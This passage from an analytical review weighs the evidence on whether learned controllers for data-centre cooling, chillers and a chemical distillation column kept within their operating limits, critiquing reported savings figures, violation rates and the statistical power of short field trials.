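The evidence on limits is weaker. Luo and colleagues show how often each controller satisfied each observation constraint for one of the two tests. BCOOLER satisfied them most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Both controllers' rates include limits that were set too tight and that the team later corrected. The paper describes BCOOLER as respecting the building managers' constraints, but these rates don't fully support that claim.

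Violations probably explain very little of the savings. PNNL estimates that running the water 1°F warmer saves about 2% of chiller power. If BCOOLER had kept the water 1°F above its limit a tenth of the time and the old controller never had, the violations would account for only about 0.2 percentage points of the savings.

Similar violation rates can also have different causes. The old controller might break a temperature limit mainly on hot afternoons, when the chillers run out of capacity, while BCOOLER might break it at low load because its networks predicted colder water than the plant delivered. At low load the plant has spare cooling capacity, so a violation is more likely to come from the controller's choice of setpoint. Luo and colleagues break down the savings by temperature and load, but not the violations.

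BCOOLER's reported violation rate may also be too low because the plant could automatically take control away from it. Suppose BCOOLER makes the water too warm at 14:00, the plant takes over at 14:10, and the water stays too warm until 15:00. BCOOLER was in control for only ten of those sixty minutes. The other fifty fall within the two hours after a handover, which the analysis excludes if it treats automatic takeovers like scheduled handovers. Luo and colleagues don't explain how they handled automatic takeovers.

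### Why the trials couldn't test each safeguard

Luo and colleagues had too few days to test their techniques one at a time. Three months of alternation gave BCOOLER about 45 days. Splitting those equally between versions with and without the uncertainty margin would have left about 22 days for each.

Suppose the margin cuts the share of days with a serious violation from 10% to 5%. A trial that ran each version for about 20 days would then be expected to have about two such days without the margin and one with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Detecting the reduction at 5% significance with 80% power would take about 430 days of each version, or well over two years in total.

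The developers could have collected some evidence more easily by recording, at each step, which action BCOOLER would have chosen without the margin. If the margin almost never changed the choice, it can't have prevented many violations. If it often did, engineers could examine those cases, though they still wouldn't know whether the rejected actions would have been harmful. Luo and colleagues don't report how often the margin changed the choice.

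They list the hand-written rules for the number of chillers among the measures they added to reduce violations. This suggests that the networks and the margin alone were not keeping violations low enough, but it doesn't show how much the rules helped.

### Two cost figures for the server floor

Lazic and colleagues compared a day of operation under their controller with a week under the conventional PID controllers. Both had the same target temperature for the air leaving each unit, set at a fixed offset from the incoming water temperature. The costs below are unitless and cover only readings close to their targets, about 74% of the data for each controller.

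| Incoming water | Server load | PID controllers | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5°C or below | 70% or less | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5°C | 70% or less | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| 20.5°C or below | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All conditions | | 142.2 | 116.7 |

The average cost fell by 17.9%, although the learned controller was more expensive when the water was cool and the load was low. Differences in conditions explain little of the fall. If both controllers had faced the same mix of conditions, the fall would have been about 16% or 17%, depending on which controller's mix is used.

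The same controller's dollar cost was only 6% lower than the PID controllers'. The two figures differ because the cost function adds up the squares of how far each fan and valve is above its minimum, and the real bill isn't proportional to that sum. Suppose two valves are 10 and 50 percentage points above their minimum. Moving both to 30 points reduces the sum of squares from 2,600 to 1,800, a fall of 31%, but if each point of opening uses the same amount of water, the water bill doesn't change.

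This kind of imbalance can occur under the PID controllers, which act independently and may leave some units nearly idle while others run at full capacity. A controller that coordinates the units can therefore improve the cost function by more than it reduces the bill. Evening out the fan speeds still saves some money, since a fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed.

The 9.3% fall in dollar cost comes from a different version, which directly controlled the temperature in the servers' cold aisles. Lazic and colleagues estimate that their approach could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs, partly because it can hold temperatures and pressures slightly higher, closer to their upper limits.

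Later papers don't always distinguish between these figures. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) describes the 17.9% as a "rigorously documented" cost reduction at Google's data centres. The 17.9% was a reduction in a mathematical cost function, measured over one day on one server floor.

The test also provides little evidence about limits. The PID controllers followed the temperature target more closely but ran at higher pressure differences. Lazic and colleagues don't report how often either system exceeded an upper limit.

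### Before-and-after comparisons

Gamble and Gao compared the performance of Google's cooling plants before and under AI control, measured in kilowatts per ton of cooling. For example, a plant that went from 0.60 to 0.42 kW per ton would have improved by 30%. Dividing by the amount of cooling removes much of the effect of changing server load, but cold weather and new equipment also reduce the power needed per ton, whichever controller is running. Gamble and Gao don't say whether they adjusted for either.

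The rise from 12% to about 30% is also hard to interpret because the graph plots a trailing twelve-month figure but begins at the launch of direct control. If the early windows included months before the launch, the line would rise as those months dropped out, even if the controller never got better. For example, if the improvement was zero before launch and a constant 30% afterwards, the trailing average would be 2.5% after one month and 22.5% after nine. If the windows included only AI control, the early points would depend on a few weeks of data from one season.

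Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the growth in training data, from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the same period. That is plausible, but any two quantities that grew during those months would look related on such a graph.

Ali and colleagues use a stronger historical baseline. They train a separate model to predict a hotel's daily energy use from the weather, using only days under the old control system. This model reproduced the energy use of a 46-day test period to within 0.07%. Once the new controller takes over, they estimate the saving as predicted minus metered energy use. The method accounts for weather, but the effect of an equipment upgrade could still be attributed to the controller.

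Gamble and Gao write that Google's controller was operating safely and dependably. They don't publish counts of violations, automatic failovers or operator overrides, so outsiders can't compare its record with the old controls' record.

The 40% saving at Yokkaichi also comes from a before-and-after comparison. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be less than the column's total steam use. If a column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, 4 of them to maintain the level, a 40% saving would be 1.6 tonnes an hour, or 16% of the total.

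The controller saved steam by using more waste heat, so the column may have needed as much heat as before. The saving also depends on how much waste heat was available in each period. Yokogawa doesn't say whether it adjusted for this or for changes in production.

### What 35 days without off-spec product can show

Yokogawa reported in 2022 that the 35-day run needed only monitoring and "basically, no human intervention". The later account in Control Global is more definite, reporting no manual takeover and no off-spec product. This is a good result for a first trial, but 35 days is too short to rule out fairly frequent failures.

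Suppose the controller has the same probability *p* of producing off-spec product each day, independently of other days. The chance of 35 clean days is (1 − *p*)^35. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 8.2%

The trial therefore rules out only daily failure rates above about 8%, at 95% confidence. A controller with that rate would spoil product about once every 12 days, or 30 times a year. Counting hours instead of days gives the same limit, because 840 hours without a failure rule out hourly rates above 0.36%, or about 8% a day.

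The days were not independent. A cold spell, a batch of raw material or a dirty heat exchanger can affect the plant for many days, so a controller that handles it well on Monday will probably handle it well on Tuesday. If conditions changed only once a week, and the controller either coped all week or failed, the trial would amount to five tests. Five successes would rule out only weekly failure rates above 45%.

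The trial also lacks a published baseline. If operators working by hand produced off-spec product once a year, they would have a 91% chance of avoiding it in any given 35 days, so a clean trial would be normal for either method. Product quality also only partly measures whether the controller kept its limits, because the liquid level can briefly leave its permitted range without spoiling the product.

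The longer operation is much better evidence. According to Control Global, the controller had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without model-related problems. If this meant no failures in about 1,460 independent days, it would rule out daily failure rates above 0.2%, or roughly one failure every 16 months. Unlike the winter trial, it covers several summers, as well as daily changes in raw material.

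But operation "without model-related problems" could still include days on which a limit was broken. The companies might, for example, attribute an upset to a faulty sensor even if the controller made it worse. The controller was also off for up to 5% of the first year. If operators switched it off in the most difficult conditions, the record leaves out the hardest tests. Because Yokogawa introduced a new model version in April 2022, the 35-day run and the later operation mostly tested different policies.

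Even so, a plant would be unlikely to keep a controller for four years if it regularly spoiled the product. The long record makes frequent serious failures unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against rare ones or small excursions in the liquid level.

### Closed-loop results from 2025 and 2026

Most research on learned control still isn't tested on a real plant. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control based on their abstracts. Eighteen relied on simulation alone, and only five used physical hardware or a production facility.

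*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of a recent deployment. The controller set fan speeds and water valves in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The operator first let it control four air-cooling units in each room, then six, then all ten or eleven. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, it used 14% to 21% less air-cooling energy per unit of server energy than the PID controllers at similar server loads. Global Data Solutions, which employs several of the researchers, supported and helped fund the work.

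That percentage covers only the air-cooling units, which used about 25 kW in one room and 37 kW in the other, while the servers used roughly 550 to 610 kW. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more, which could shift some of the energy use to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked this in two before-and-after tests and found that the chilled-water pumps and the incoming water temperature stayed about the same.

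The safeguards differ from BCOOLER's. During training, the program received a penalty for departing from logged actions and another for warm air. For each sensor reading *T* in a cold aisle, where the limit was 25°C, the temperature penalty was proportional to

ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

The penalty is 0.13 at 23°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C. It starts to grow below the limit, so the program can reduce it by keeping the temperature further below the limit.

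In operation, each command was the average of the policy's latest five outputs, which were five minutes apart. If the policy switched to 100% fan speed after a long period at 50% and stayed there, the fan would go to 60% at once and reach 100% twenty minutes later. Averaging reduces the effect of a single bad output but also delays corrections.

Zhan and colleagues observed no temperature violations in 2,000 hours, which rules out daily violation rates above about 3.5% by the same calculation as for Yokkaichi. But the controller kept the cold aisles well below 25°C, and in one comparison slightly cooler than the PID controllers did. It saved energy without running near the temperature limit, so the absence of violations is only weak evidence that its safeguards would work near it.

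*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) looked at a simpler case, in which two controllers set the thermostat in an occupied house. A fixed rule prohibited both from choosing a setpoint below 17°C, and the learned controller began by imitating the historical controller. According to the study, the 17°C rule kept the house at a safe temperature whatever the controller chose. This is true only if the heating can reach the setpoint, and on a very cold night a house with a weak heater could still fall below 17°C.

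Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, tested policies for a real data-centre cooling system in a digital twin, a simulation that they keep updating with plant data. An expert also verifies the policies. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* reports savings of up to 4.09% without violating the service-level agreement. That agreement covers what the operator promises its customers, so it may allow conditions that the plant's engineers would want to avoid. Because an expert verifies the policies, the result also isn't clear evidence of how they would perform without human approval.

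A learned controller can perform well overall but do worse on one limit. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, the learned controller broke the minimum-load limit for chillers more often than the rule-based one. These violations were short and occurred when the campus needed less than 300 kW of cooling. The study still concludes that the learned controller had "superior constraint adherence", because it did as well or better on other measures.

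Even studies that report comfort use different measures. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) lists one controller whose effect on comfort was less than 0.5°C, another that stayed within 1.2°C of its setpoints, and a third that kept the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10%. Without the underlying temperature readings, nobody can rank the three by how well they kept their limits.

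### Safeguards or easy conditions?

The low number of reported failures may mean that the safeguards kept the controllers from exploiting model error at process limits, or that the plants gave them few opportunities to do so.

A large volume of water warms slowly, so a controller that reads the sensors every few minutes can correct many mistakes before they matter. A narrow task also helps. The Yokkaichi policy sets only two valves, which leaves engineers fewer combinations to check. Zhan and colleagues' controller saved energy while staying well below its limit. An unprotected controller might have stayed within limits equally well in these conditions.

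An optimizer can break a limit even in a small, slow cooling system. Zhan and colleagues compared several controllers in a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where each controller chose a single temperature setpoint every two minutes. Two of the rival methods, CCA and CQL, did poorly at staying within the temperature limit, even though CQL is designed to lower its estimates for unfamiliar actions.

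These violations don't prove constraint exploitation. The team had lowered the limit to 22°C to make the task harder, and a controller may break such a limit because its reward weights energy too heavily. The energy results are also confusing, because Zhan and colleagues write that CCA and CQL used less energy but also that their own method was the most efficient at every load.

The hotel project of Ali and colleagues shows more clearly how a controller could exploit model error. They trained their first controller in a simulator built from the building's logs. In the logs, cooling valves were often open when rooms were hot, because the old controller opened them in response to heat. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the valve's real cooling effect. An optimizer could then have learned to close the valve both to save energy and to cool the room. The team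 replaced this version before it controlled any valves, so it did no harm, but the error arose even though the task was only to set one valve per unit.

Limit violations were clearly possible at the Trane sites too, since BCOOLER at times ran the supply water right at its limit and the plant sometimes removed BCOOLER from control. The safeguards probably prevented some violations, but the published data can't show how many of these would have come from exploiting model error.

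At Yokkaichi, the best evidence that a safeguard worked comes from the period when operators entered the controller's values by hand. The liquid level swung too widely, so engineers improved the model before they gave it direct control. The companies don't report whether a valve limit, alarm or interlock was ever triggered during the closed-loop period. If none was, the clean record in that period would be due more to the earlier corrections and the forgiving conditions than to the protections around the running controller.
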